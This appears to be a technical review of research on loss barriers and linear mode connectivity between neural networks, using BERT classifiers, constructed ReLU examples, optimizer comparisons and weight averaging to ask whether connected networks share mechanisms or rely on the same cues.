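Juneja and colleagues measured the convexity gap between every pair of classifiers on ordinary MNLI sentences, then used an algorithm to sort the classifiers into two groups with small gaps within each. The smaller group had 12 members. They did the same for 100 classifiers trained on QQP, a collection of question pairs, to detect duplicate questions. The matching diagnostic set, PAWS, contains questions with rearranged words.

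The table gives each group's average, plus or minus one standard deviation. The last column gives the difference divided by the larger group's standard deviation. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and false duplicates.

| Test | Larger group | Smaller group | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 84.4% ± 0.2 | 83.9% ± 0.2 | 2.5 |
| HANS, pairs with shared words, accuracy | 30.1% ± 11.0 | 9.6% ± 3.3 | 1.9 |
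| QQP, F1 | 0.879 ± 0.001 | 0.872 ± 0.002 | 7.0 |
| PAWS, F1 | 0.436 ± 0.005 | 0.424 ± 0.004 | 2.4 |

The groups clearly differ on HANS, but the larger group averages only 30%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so most of its members also tend to rely on shared words. Scores also vary widely within that group. A classifier's position accounts for only about 42% of the variation in HANS scores (a correlation of −0.65), although the correlation was stronger in the main analysis, which used 512 examples instead of 256.

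### Strategy or general quality?

The groups also differ on ordinary test data, and by more standard deviations than on the diagnostic sets. The barriers might therefore separate better classifiers from worse ones, regardless of their strategies. Juneja and colleagues give several replies to this objection.

One reply compares the best model in the smaller group with the larger group's average. That model is 1.3 standard deviations below the average on HANS but only 1.0 below on MNLI. This comparison is weak evidence because the pattern reverses for question pairs, where the gap is 0.6 on PAWS and 5.0 on ordinary QQP data. Juneja and colleagues accept that the PAWS shortcut may be the wrong description of how the two question-pair groups differ.

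Another part of HANS gives better evidence that the two groups differ in more than general quality. It tests whether a classifier wrongly infers a clause from the sentence containing it, such as "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". A classifier has to recognize clauses to make this mistake. Classifiers that did well on these pairs tended to be in the smaller group, which did worse on pairs with shared words. A difference in general quality would not produce this reversal. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger group uses grammatical structure, sometimes wrongly, while the smaller group treats sentences as unordered sets of words.

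The link between the gaps and ordinary accuracy may also look stronger than it is, because Juneja and colleagues measured both on the same validation sentences, whose quirks affected both results. They used validation sentences because the official test sets are not public. Gaps measured on the training data also predicted HANS scores.

There are two other possible geometric explanations. Some classifiers might sit in sharper minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss more, but sharpness predicted HANS scores poorly. The gap might also merely reflect the distance between two sets of weights. Distance predicted strategies well, so the results don't entirely rule this out, but the relation between distance and gap was different within the groups than between them.

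The symmetries that complicate comparisons of independently trained networks are unlikely to cause these barriers. All the classifiers started from the same pretrained weights, so their neurons began in the same order and orientation. Juneja and colleagues ran the alignment methods from *Git Re-Basin*, which left every neuron in place. They acknowledge that the methods might have missed a useful permutation, but the shared starting point makes this less worrying than for networks trained from scratch.

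Longer training did not remove the division either. The question-pair classifiers near the boundary between the groups sometimes drifted toward the larger group as they trained, but those near the centre of a group moved further into it.

### How far the pattern extends

Juneja and colleagues also tried other tasks and training methods, with mixed results. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, only one of 48 classifiers had substantial gaps with the others. It was average on ordinary test sentences but 2.6 standard deviations above average on sentences from unfamiliar sources. This fits the pattern, and general quality doesn't confound the result, but it is only one network.

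The pattern did not hold for RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. The gaps between classifiers fine-tuned from RoBERTa were about as large as those between BERT classifiers, but they did not divide the classifiers into clear groups. A large gap between two RoBERTa classifiers is therefore much weaker evidence that they follow different strategies.

Changing the training procedure can remove most of the barriers without a comparable change in behaviour, as measured by HANS scores. When Juneja and colleagues trained only BERT's new output layer before fine-tuning the whole network, the gaps shrank greatly and the clear division into groups disappeared, but the distribution of HANS scores shifted only slightly.

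Earlier studies had usually found that image classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained network were connected. Juneja and colleagues suggest that image classifiers may depend more on local textures, while understanding a sentence requires one consistent analysis of the whole. They leave open whether image classifiers would also form separate groups if researchers looked for particular misleading cues. Lubana and colleagues found barriers between image classifiers that used different cues, but they had to create the difference in cues themselves.

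The two sets of experiments agree on curved paths. Juneja and colleagues connected a classifier from each group by a curve along which the loss on MNLI stayed nearly constant but the loss on HANS rose to a peak.

### Missing a better permutation

For networks trained from scratch, the search for a permutation can fail even when a good one exists. *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, which is mainly about network width, contains a clear example. It tests the midpoint between the weights of two independently trained, very wide networks, with and without first matching their neurons by their weights. The table gives the resulting loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over three pairs of networks.

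| Network and data | Width, relative to standard | Without permutation | With the permutation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 16 times | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, clothing images | 16 times | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16 times | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32 times | 2.7 | 5.1 |

In three of the four cases, the average barrier was higher after alignment than before. Leaving every neuron in place is one of the permutations available to the search, so for some pairs there must have been a permutation with a lower barrier than the one it found. The results vary a lot between pairs, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The search fails because it minimizes the distance between the weights, and the closest match does not always have the lowest barrier.

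A report of the lowest barrier found should include the unaligned barrier among the candidates. Restarting the search from several random orderings also helps, as does running a method that directly lowers the loss on the path.

### Networks too narrow to connect

Sometimes no permutation removes the barrier, however good the search is. *Git Re-Basin* gives a constructed example of two weight settings that both solve a small classification problem but have a barrier between them under every reordering of neurons. Training did not produce these weights, so the example does not refute the conjecture of Entezari and colleagues, which concerns solutions that training finds.

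A smaller example, with the same structure as a construction by Zhang and colleagues, shows how a lack of neurons causes the problem. The data consist of four points, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The correct output is 1 for the two points on the horizontal axis and 2 for the two on the vertical axis. Two networks with two ReLU neurons each fit these data perfectly:

A: relu(x₁ + 2x₂) + relu(−x₁ − 2x₂) = |x₁ + 2x₂|

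B: relu(x₁ − 2x₂) + relu(−x₁ + 2x₂) = |x₁ − 2x₂|

Each point has two attributes, its axis and its sign. Changing the sign does not affect either network's loss, and changing the axis raises the loss of both, so the networks have the same invariances. But averaging their weights gives |x₁| with one order of the neurons, which is 0 on the vertical axis, and |2x₂| with the other, which is 0 on the horizontal axis.

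Neither rescaling nor a curved path removes the barrier. A neuron of this kind can be active on (0, 1) or (0, −1), but not both, and the same is true of the two points on the horizontal axis. All four points need a positive output, so each of the two neurons must be active on two of them. Turning A into B requires one of the incoming weights to change sign. When that weight is zero, one of the four points activates neither neuron, so the output there is 0.

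Training can reach both networks. If some random starting weights lead to A, reversing the sign of every weight on x₂ gives an equally likely start that leads to B, because the data are the same when x₂ changes sign. The pair is therefore a counterexample to the conjecture of Lubana and colleagues for networks with two neurons, as long as the axis and the sign are the only attributes tested. It is not a counterexample if sharing a mechanism means computing the same function, because at (1, 1), which is not in the data, A outputs 3 and B outputs 1.

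### How width and weight decay affect barriers

Two extra neurons change the outcome. Suppose that both networks have four neurons, that A uses the first two and B the last two, and that all weights of the unused neurons are zero. Both the incoming and the outgoing weights of A's neurons shrink in proportion to 1 − t along the path, and those of B's neurons grow in proportion to t. The output is therefore

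(1 − t)²·A(x) + t²·B(x)

Halfway along the path, the network's output is exactly half the correct value at all four points. The squared error still rises, but doubling the output removes it. In a classifier, halving all the class scores would not change which class scores highest.

*Do We Really Need Permutations?* proposes that something similar happens in very wide trained networks. At layer k of the interpolated network, the signals are approximately (1 − t)ᵏ times those of A plus tᵏ times those of B. Two conditions are enough to produce this in networks without biases:

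- The weights of each network give almost no response to the signals of the other.
- Applying ReLU to the sum of the two networks' signals gives nearly the same result as applying it to each and then adding.

The second condition can hold approximately for long vectors, even though it fails for some pairs of numbers. For example, relu(3 − 2) is 1, but relu(3) + relu(−2) is 3. For two long vectors of random, normally distributed numbers, the relu of the sum and the sum of the relus have a cosine similarity of about 0.93, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was higher in wide trained networks, because most neurons in a layer were barely active and the active ones in A and B overlapped little.

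With enough width, the interpolated network therefore behaves like A and B running side by side. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, its accuracy approached that of the original networks without any permutation, and even after random permutations. The loss barrier approached zero only after recalibration, which multiplies all class scores by one constant. The paper chose that constant on 20% of the test images and measured the loss on the rest. A high loss barrier with a small accuracy barrier may mean only that the scores have shrunk.

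Low barriers depended on weight decay as well as width. Most of these experiments used a weight decay of 0.003. With 0.0001, the wide VGG-11 and ResNet-20 networks had large barriers again. Weaker weight decay left more neurons active, so the signals of the two networks interfered. Lubana and colleagues also trained their image classifiers with a weight decay of 0.0001, and they did not widen them. Under those conditions, independently trained networks may keep a barrier even if they use the same cue.

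### Different optimizers

The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, may have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues compare AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, with Muon, a newer one. Earlier theory shows that if training with weight decay converges, AdamW keeps every weight below some limit, while Muon limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix, the most the matrix can stretch any input.

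Limiting the size of single weights can favour a different solution from limiting singular values. Suppose a dataset has two disconnected solutions, each with two neurons. The incoming weights are (3, 0) and (−3, 0) in the first solution, and (2.5, 2.5) and (−2.5, −2.5) in the second. The largest single weight is 3 in the first and 2.5 in the second, so a limit of 2.7 on single weights allows only the second. The largest singular value is about 4.2 in the first and 5 in the second, so a limit of 4.5 on singular values allows only the first.

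Zhang and colleagues prove that there is a dataset on which a zero-loss path connects two solutions that satisfy the same optimizer's limit, up to a reordering of neurons. On the same dataset, however, any path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution, straight or curved, reaches a loss of at least 1/2, where the loss is half the total squared error. The proof depends on the network being narrow. In wide enough networks of this type, zero-loss paths connect all perfect solutions, although these paths may have to leave the region that an optimizer favours.

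Zhang and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models, with about 30 million parameters, on five text collections and aligned them with the method from *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. Their experiments show how large a barrier can remain after alignment when the training recipe is the same.

| Path between two aligned models | Loss barrier, AdamW | Loss barrier, Muon |
|---|---|---|
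| Straight | 0.26 to 0.45 | 0.18 to 0.43 |
| With one trained bend | 0.04 to 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.06 |

Two models that differ only in their random seed can have a barrier of 0.45 after alignment, so a barrier of that size between an AdamW model and a Muon model would not show that the optimizer changed the mechanism, or even that it raised the barrier.

Zhang and colleagues found a bent path between a model trained with AdamW and one trained with Muon. The loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55 at the points they list, but the weights changed considerably along the path. The stable rank of one weight matrix, which measures how evenly its strength is spread over different directions, rose from 61 to 140. This difference in the weights may or may not correspond to a difference in what the models compute.

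### Checks that separate the explanations

Each of these causes leads to a different prediction about networks known to use the same cue. One can train such networks on data that contain only one useful cue, then confirm with counterfactual test sets that they use it.

| Possible cause of the barrier | Check | Result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The search missed a better alignment | Restart the search, and also search for a low loss on the path directly | The lowest barrier keeps falling |
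| Normalization statistics or shrunken scores | Correct the statistics and recalibrate the class scores | The barrier nearly disappears |
| The networks are too narrow | Train same-cue pairs at several widths | Their barrier falls as width grows |
| Weight decay or optimizer | Train same-cue pairs with matching and with different settings | The barrier depends on the settings |
| Distance from the starting weights | Fine-tune on unchanged data until the weights have moved equally far | The barrier is just as high |

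The most useful comparison is between same-cue and different-cue pairs that match in everything else. Suppose that, after alignment, same-cue pairs lose between 25 and 35 points of accuracy at the worst point on the path. A 60-point loss in a different-cue pair would then be evidence of a difference in mechanism, but a 30-point loss would not, even though that barrier is high.

The comparison needs several networks of each kind, and the number of pairs can overstate the evidence. Ten networks form 45 pairs, but each network appears in nine of them, so one unusual network can produce nine high barriers. In the CoLA experiment, the single outlier among the 48 classifiers accounted for all the substantial gaps.

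Widening networks can lower the barriers between different-cue pairs too. Two networks that run side by side without interfering need not use the same cue, so a barrier that disappears in wider networks does not show that the narrower ones shared a mechanism. The relevant test is whether same-cue and different-cue pairs still differ at each width.

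## What a zero barrier proves

Two models can have a barrier of exactly zero and still give opposite answers on inputs unlike the training data. Suppose the training data for the earlier linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has x₁ = x₂ = y, where y is 1 or −1. Model A with weights (1, 0), model B with weights (0, 1) and every model on the line segment between them fit this data perfectly. If someone sets x₂ to −x₁ and leaves x₁ and y alone, A still outputs y, but B outputs −y.

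The squared-error barrier is also zero on the altered data, so measuring it there does not expose the difference. At point t the output is now (1 − 2t)y, so the squared error is 4t². The endpoint errors are 0 and 4, and their weighted average is 4t, which is never less than 4t² when t is between 0 and 1. With squared error, only B's own loss of 4 reveals the problem. If the models classify by the sign of the output, a barrier does appear in accuracy, because every answer is wrong just past the halfway point, where the weighted average of the endpoint accuracies is about 50%.

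### Convex losses

The linear model has no barriers because its loss is convex in the weights. This means that for any two weight settings A and B, and any t between 0 and 1,

L((1 − t)A + tB) ≤ (1 − t)·L(A) + t·L(B)

The barrier is the largest violation of this inequality on the path. A convex loss never violates it, so the barrier between any two weight settings, trained or not, is zero, and we learn nothing about the pair from measuring it. The necessity claim is then trivially true, and the sufficiency claim is false if any two good solutions use different mechanisms.

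A deep network's squared-error or cross-entropy loss is convex in the weights of an ordinary last layer, though not in all its weights together, because the outputs are linear in the last layer's weights. Suppose a network for the boats and planes computes both a shape score and a background score in its second-to-last layer. Two copies of it differ only in the last layer, which uses the shape score in one copy and the background score in the other. The copies rely on different cues, but they have no loss barrier between them on the training photographs, on planes pasted onto the sea, or on any other dataset.

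Regions between trained networks can also look convex when all the weights differ. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) forked training runs into many branches and sampled random weighted averages of their final weights. If the fork came late enough, these averages almost always had a lower training loss than the nearest endpoints. The loss still curved slightly downward in some directions throughout training, so it was not strictly convex. But in such a region, if we already know that two branches forked late, we learn little more from a low barrier between them.

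### Nearly linear fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a large pretrained model can come close to the convex case. If it moves the weights only a little, from θ₀ to θ, a linear approximation may describe the outputs well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) is the rate at which the output changes with each weight at the starting point θ₀. Since θ₀ is fixed, the approximate output changes at a constant rate along any straight path, and the loss is nearly convex wherever the approximation holds. If the approximation is within 0.01 of every class score at both endpoints and along the path, the cross-entropy barrier can't exceed 0.04, whatever the two networks have learned.

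In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) studied when this happens. They require each training step to change the output about as much as the linear approximation predicts, and the gradient to stay about the same as before fine-tuning. In experiments on 14 language tasks, the linearized model performed well only when they phrased the task as filling in a blank, for example by adding "It was ___" to a film review. They argue that this is because a good pretrained model already fills in such blanks fairly well, so the errors that drive training are small. Their theory does not cover a new output layer with random weights, which starts with large errors.

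Training the output layer first shrank the gaps between Juneja and colleagues' BERT classifiers but hardly changed their HANS scores. This may be because more nearly linear fine-tuning can remove barriers without removing differences in strategy.

Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights can also push fine-tuning toward the linear case. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) did this in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. They trained a small set of weights added to RoBERTa to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and compared the result with a linearized model.

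| Strength of the penalty | Distance from the pretrained weights | Difference between the outputs of the two models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

The strongest penalty cut the distance by 88% but the difference in outputs by only 39%, and a mild penalty increased that difference. Staying close to the pretrained weights therefore does not guarantee linear behaviour.

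For a pair of fine-tuned networks, one can compare the outputs of the network halfway between them with the average of the pair's outputs. If they match, the halfway network's loss can't exceed the average of the pair's losses, however different the two networks are. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, call a similar pattern in the hidden layers "layerwise linear feature connectivity".

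### Which neurons are active on a flat path

In a network with ReLU neurons, a flat path can reveal something about the computation. Lubana and colleagues analyse a network with one hidden layer whose output is the plain average of its N neurons:

f(x) = (1/N)·(relu(w₁·x) + … + relu(w_N·x))

Here w₁ to w_N are the neurons' incoming weights, and a neuron is active when its input w·x is above zero. Lubana and colleagues prove that if two such networks fit the training data perfectly and are linearly connected, each neuron is active on the same training inputs in both.

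A short argument from convexity gives nearly the same result. For any one training input, each neuron's input changes at a constant rate along the path. If a neuron's input stays positive or stays negative, the neuron contributes the weighted average of its two endpoint contributions. If its input goes from 1 to −1, it contributes nothing at the halfway point, although the average of its endpoint contributions is 1/2. No other neuron can make up this shortfall, because relu is convex and so never rises above the weighted average, and the network's output would drop below the correct value. On a perfectly flat path, therefore, no neuron's input can be positive at one end and negative at the other.

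A low but nonzero barrier allows some exceptions. With 512 neurons, one neuron whose input goes from 1 to −1 lowers the output at the halfway point by only 1/1,024, which adds about a millionth to the squared error on that training input.

The argument fails when outgoing weights have different signs. For example, two neurons can have outgoing weights of 1 and −1 while the incoming weight w of each moves from 1 to −1. Their combined output is relu(wx) − relu(wx), which is zero all along the path. For x = 1, both neurons are active at the start and inactive at the end. Adding this pair to any network leaves its function unchanged, so the path stays flat while the set of active neurons changes. Trained networks normally have outgoing weights of both signs, so the lemma doesn't hold for them in general.

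### Attributes of different complexity

The lemma leads to a theorem that no permutation linearly connects two networks that use attributes of different complexity. Lubana and colleagues measure an attribute's complexity by how many thresholds a network needs to read the class from it. They argue that a neuron that helps read a more complex attribute is active on a smaller share of inputs. The two networks' active neurons then can't match under any permutation, which the lemma requires for a linear connection.

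The complex cue in the paper's experiment alternates between the classes in five bands, and the simplified network cannot fit it. At least one band with the correct output 1 lies between two bands with the correct output 0. An average of ReLU neurons is a convex function of its input, so if the output is 0 in two bands, it can't be 1 in a band between them. Fitting this cue alone requires some negative outgoing weights, which the lemma does not cover. The theorem assumes a perfect fit, so it does not apply to networks that rely on the five-band cue.

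Unused neurons cause a further problem. Suppose y is 0 or 1, x₁ = y, and x₂ is y or −y at random. Reading y takes one threshold from x₁ but two from x₂. The two networks below have three neurons each. All outgoing weights are 1, since the factor 1/N makes no difference here.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | relu(x₁) | 0 | 0 | relu(x₁) |
| Network B | 0 | relu(x₂) | relu(−x₂) | \|x₂\| |

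On the linear path, the contribution of A's neuron shrinks as that of B's neurons grows. The output on the training data is (1 − t)y + ty = y, so the barrier is zero, although the networks use attributes of different complexity. The lemma as Lubana and colleagues word it would rule out this case, because under that wording a neuron with an input of exactly zero is inactive. But the convexity argument excludes only a change in the input from positive to negative.

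Excluding blank neurons does not rescue the theorem's conclusion. If each network computes 0.9 times its original output plus 0.1 times the other's, the same neurons are active in both networks on every training input, and the path is still flat. But on the new input (1, 0), A outputs 0.9 and B outputs 0.1. These networks strictly count as mechanistically similar because neither is completely invariant to either attribute, but in practice they still rely on different cues.

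### The direction of the theorem

Even where the theorem holds, it supports a different claim from the conjecture. Under the theorem, networks whose mechanisms differ in complexity have a barrier under every permutation, so if some permutation removes the barrier, their mechanisms don't differ in complexity. This is a limited version of the sufficiency claim, whereas the conjecture is the necessity claim. Lubana and colleagues present the theorem as verifying the conjecture in a simplified setting, but the theorem is closer to the conjecture's converse. Barez and colleagues still report the conjecture as a conjecture in their 2026 survey.

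Proving the conjecture through active neurons would require showing that networks with the same invariances have matching active neurons under some permutation, and that networks with matching active neurons have a low barrier.

In the simplified network, matching active neurons guarantee a flat path. No neuron's input changes sign along the path, so the output at every point is a weighted average of two correct outputs. Lubana and colleagues say that this guarantee extends to other networks, but it can fail when outgoing weights also vary. For example, neurons with incoming and outgoing weights (1, 1) and (10, 1/10) are active on the same inputs and both have slope 1, but halfway between them the slope is 3.025.

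*Piecewise linear activations substantially shape the loss surfaces of neural networks* (He, Wang and Tao, 2020) divides the weight settings of a ReLU network into cells, so that each training input activates the same neurons throughout a cell. In a network with one hidden layer and a convex loss, the loss in each cell is convex in a transformed version of the weights. If the network has one output, the transformed weights are the products of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. A continuous path of constant loss joins all the minima in a cell, but it need not be straight in the original weights.

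The other step fails even in the simplified network. The earlier two-neuron networks |x₁ + 2x₂| and |x₁ − 2x₂| have the same invariances on their four training points, and all their outgoing weights are 1. In the first network, one neuron is active on both (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the second, different neurons are active on those two points. No permutation of the neurons can change that, so the networks share their invariances but not their active neurons.

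This pair also contradicts Lubana and colleagues' claim that if two networks have equal shares of active neurons, some permutation must connect them. In both of these networks, exactly half of the neurons are active on each of the four points, yet there is a barrier under either ordering. If the shares are equal on an input, some permutation matches the active neurons on that input, but connecting the networks requires one permutation that works for all inputs at once.

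### Attributes of equal complexity

Lubana and colleagues concede that two networks could be linearly connected and have similar active neurons while using different attributes of equal complexity. The opening example becomes such a case if y is 0 or 1 and each model has one ReLU neuron, with weights (1, 0) in the first model and (0, 1) in the second. In both models the neuron is active exactly when y = 1, and the loss is constant along the linear path between them. On the new input (1, 0), the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

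They regard this possibility as "practically not feasible". They argue that gradient descent tends toward the solution with the widest margin between the classes, and that this solution uses all the available attributes of equal complexity. If the training data contain both attributes, a network will learn both, so a second network has no separate mechanism to learn. A summary of their findings therefore marks networks with different mechanisms as not linearly connected, apart from "primarily theoretical" exceptions.

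The argument works for the linear model if training starts from zero. Since x₁ = x₂, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so training ends at (0.5, 0.5). But training that starts from (0.5, −0.5) keeps the initial difference between the weights and ends at (1, 0). Weight decay would gradually remove this difference.

A network can also rely unequally on two equally complex attributes. If x₁ = y and x₂ = 0.1y, each takes one threshold to read, but the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights is about (0.99, 0.10), so x₂ supplies only 1% of the output. Reliance also depends on the training regime. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies networks in which each input has its own chain of weights. Training finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights in the nearly linear regime, and the one with the smallest sum of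 absolute weights in the rich regime. If x₁ = y and x₂ = 0.9y, these solutions are about (0.55, 0.50) and (1, 0), so only the first uses both attributes. The paper analyses how the pretrained weights shift fine-tuning between the two regimes.

The larger problem is that researchers often compare networks trained on different data. Suppose A trains on data in which both attributes predict the class and ends at (0.5, 0.5), while B trains on data in which only x₂ does and ends at (0, 1). Every point on the line between them fits A's data perfectly, so the barrier on that data is zero. But randomizing x₁ raises A's loss and leaves B's unchanged, so the two networks have different invariances. Even though A has learned everything B has, as Lubana and colleagues argue, the sufficiency claim fails.

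They pair networks this way in their own experiments, training one on images that contain a cue and the other on images without it. Such comparisons can show whether clean data have removed a network's reliance on a cue, so the exception can arise just when someone would want to rely on a low barrier.

### Can one region contain two algorithms?

The forum post *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* challenges the idea that each region of low loss has its own algorithm. Its evidence is grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later starts to answer new ones correctly. Analysis of a network that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic) found that the circuits for the general method begin to form almost as soon as training starts. The general method then improves gradually, while memorization determines most of the output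 for a long time. The post concludes that a network can build a second algorithm while it seems to be descending into the region of the first.

One commenter replies that points in the same basin must implement the same algorithm. On this account, internal symmetries relate all the points in a basin, and adding or removing any piece of circuitry moves the network to a different basin. A network would therefore pass through dozens of basins during grokking. But if a basin contains only one algorithm by definition, a low barrier can't establish that two networks are in the same basin. We would first have to compare their algorithms.

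Another commenter cites the papers by Lubana et al. and Juneja et al. as evidence that networks share a basin if and only if they generalize in similar ways. A reply points out that those results concern straight paths, and curved paths do connect networks with different mechanisms. A commenter also questions the proof that such curves always exist, because one of the theorems behind it assumes a single solution up to permutation, which would leave no different mechanisms to connect. The same commenter later accepts that another cited theorem supports the result, but only if some layer has two neurons per training example. For 50,000 images, that would mean 100,000 neurons in one layer.

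Linearly connected networks can use different algorithms. Grokking doesn't establish this, because it concerns one network on a winding path through training, and the post doesn't report the barrier between an early and a late version. A constructed example does. A network can contain a lookup table for the training examples and, in separate neurons, a general method for addition. Changing only the last layer can shift the output from the table to the general method. The loss is convex in that layer's weights, so there is no barrier on the training examples or on new ones. The network at one endpoint memorizes and the network at the other adds, so their losses differ on new examples.

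Two linearly connected networks can differ in their internal computation even when the function stays the same along the whole path. In the earlier pair of shape networks, only one computes a background score, which goes unused. If the networks differ only in the incoming weights of the neuron for that score, and its outgoing weight is zero in both, every network on the path gives the same output on every input, so the barrier is zero on any dataset. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) makes a related point about deep linear networks, whose hidden representations and overall function can change independently. This contradicts the commenter's view that networks in one region must share their intermediate representations, unless the definition of a region already requires it.

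## Connected networks that behave differently on shifted or rare inputs

The connected pairs with different mechanisms described so far were built by hand. Ordinary training also produces networks that are linearly connected but behave differently, often on inputs that are rare in the test data or come from another source.

### Why rare inputs barely move the barrier

A barrier depends on the mean loss over a dataset, so a rare kind of input hardly affects it, even when a network handles that input badly. Suppose two networks agree on everything except 1 input in 10,000. On that input, network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and network B gives it 0.006, so their losses are about 0.1 and 5.1. Their mean losses then differ by only about 5/10,000, or 0.0005.

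A hill on the path shrinks in the same way. If rare inputs make up a share p of the data,

barrier(all data) ≤ (1 − p)·barrier(ordinary inputs) + p·barrier(rare inputs)

If rare inputs make up a fraction p = 0.0001 of all inputs, a barrier of 5 on them adds at most 0.0005 to the total barrier. For comparison, Li and Shen's best alignment of two Pythia-160M models left a barrier of 0.18, which is 360 times as large.

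The test data may also contain no such input. If these inputs occur once in 10,000, a random test set of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, and a sample of 512, the size Juneja and colleagues used, has a 95% chance. A larger sample makes a miss less likely, but the expected effect on the mean stays at 0.0005. Comparing the two networks' answers one input at a time works better and needs no labels. With about 30,000 random inputs, this comparison has a 95% chance of catching a disagreement that occurs once in 10,000.

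Measuring the barrier only on the rare inputs may not help either. If the loss on those inputs rises in a straight line from 0.1 at A to 5.1 at B, the barrier is zero, as it was for the earlier linear models on altered data.

### Fine-tuned copies of one network

Copies of one pretrained network often stay linearly connected after fine-tuning. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned copies of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick drawings. They generally found no barrier in accuracy or loss between two copies fine-tuned on the same images. Two networks trained from scratch had a clear barrier between them, even when they started from the same random weights.

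The connected copies still made different mistakes. The table compares two pairs of networks on clip art.

| Pair | Images both got wrong | Images only one got wrong | Unshared errors as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copies (connected) | 3,165 | 1,203 | 28% |
| Trained from scratch (not connected) | 5,359 | 1,631 | 23% |

Neyshabur and colleagues point out that the fine-tuned copies have fewer unshared errors, but the copies also have fewer errors overall, and a slightly larger fraction of those errors is unshared. After a correction for the overlap expected by chance, the fine-tuned copies' errors are about as similar as the other pair's. In this comparison, the barrier did not show whether two networks make the same mistakes.

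The fine-tuned copies must differ in function, since on about 8% of the test images exactly one of them is right. It is unclear whether they also differ in their invariances. They might rely on different cues, or they might differ only on images near their decision boundaries.

Copies fine-tuned on different kinds of pictures also had no barrier between them. Neyshabur and colleagues interpolated between, for example, a copy fine-tuned on photographs and one fine-tuned on quick drawings, and tested the path on clip art. Accuracy rose in the middle of the path. They concluded that all the fine-tuned copies lie in one basin.

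Their formal definition of a basin requires most points in a region to have a loss close to the region's average, and the loss to rise outside the region. For the clip art copies, the error rate within the region differed on average from its mean by at most about half a percentage point. Two points can meet this condition and still err on different images, because the definition uses only the overall error rate.

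### What a gain from averaging implies

If averaging the weights of several networks produces a more accurate one, the networks are probably not interchangeable. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this on CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions. They fine-tuned 72 copies on ImageNet with randomly chosen training settings, such as learning rate and weight decay, and averaged their weights.

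They also tested the results on five shifted datasets: newly collected photographs, artistic renditions, sketches, objects in varied scenes, and photographs that an older network had misclassified.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of the five shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single copy on ImageNet | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Second-best copy | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Average of all the weights | 80.0% | 51.5% |
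| Greedy average | 81.0% | 50.8% |
| Combined predictions of all copies | 81.2% | 50.8% |

The greedy average adds copies in order of accuracy and keeps each one only if accuracy on held-out images does not fall. It kept 5 of the 72, so its success does not show that all 72 are connected. Wortsman and colleagues found barriers between some copies, mainly those fine-tuned with high learning rates.

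When networks are close together, averaging their weights has nearly the same effect as averaging their outputs. If all the outputs were identical, averaging would change nothing, so a gain suggests that the networks compute different functions. But it does not suggest that they use different cues, because averaging also cancels random errors. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, separate the two effects. For M networks from the same training recipe, the expected squared error of the average is approximately

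bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M)·covariance

The bias is the error that remains after averaging over many training runs. The variance measures how much the predictions change from run to run, and the covariance measures how much two runs tend to err in the same direction. The approximation gets worse as the weights move apart.

Suppose bias² is 0.10, the variance is 0.04 and the covariance is 0.01. A single network has an expected error of 0.14, and the average of 20 networks has an error of about 0.11. All 20 could still rely on the same cue and differ only in random fluctuations around it. If the covariance were also 0.04, averaging would not reduce the error.

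Ramé and colleagues averaged the weights of fine-tuned networks and tested the result on DomainBed, a benchmark whose test images come from a source or style absent from the training data. Single networks scored 65.6% on average, while the network made by averaging the weights of 60 of them scored 68.0%. In a closer study of one of the datasets, averaging helped more when the networks had a higher ratio of unshared to shared errors.

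Averaging did not help on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the correlation between colour and label reverses between training and test. If every network relies on colour, their average does too. The gains on DomainBed are therefore good evidence that the networks compute different functions, but the gains may come entirely from averaging out noise.

Networks trained with different objectives could rely on different cues. On one DomainBed test, Ramé and colleagues averaged networks trained with three objectives, including one meant to make features less dependent on the source of the image. The average scored 68.4%, compared with 67.3% to 67.8% for averages of networks trained with a single objective. The standard deviations were about 0.4 points, so this is only weak evidence that the objectives led the networks to use different cues.

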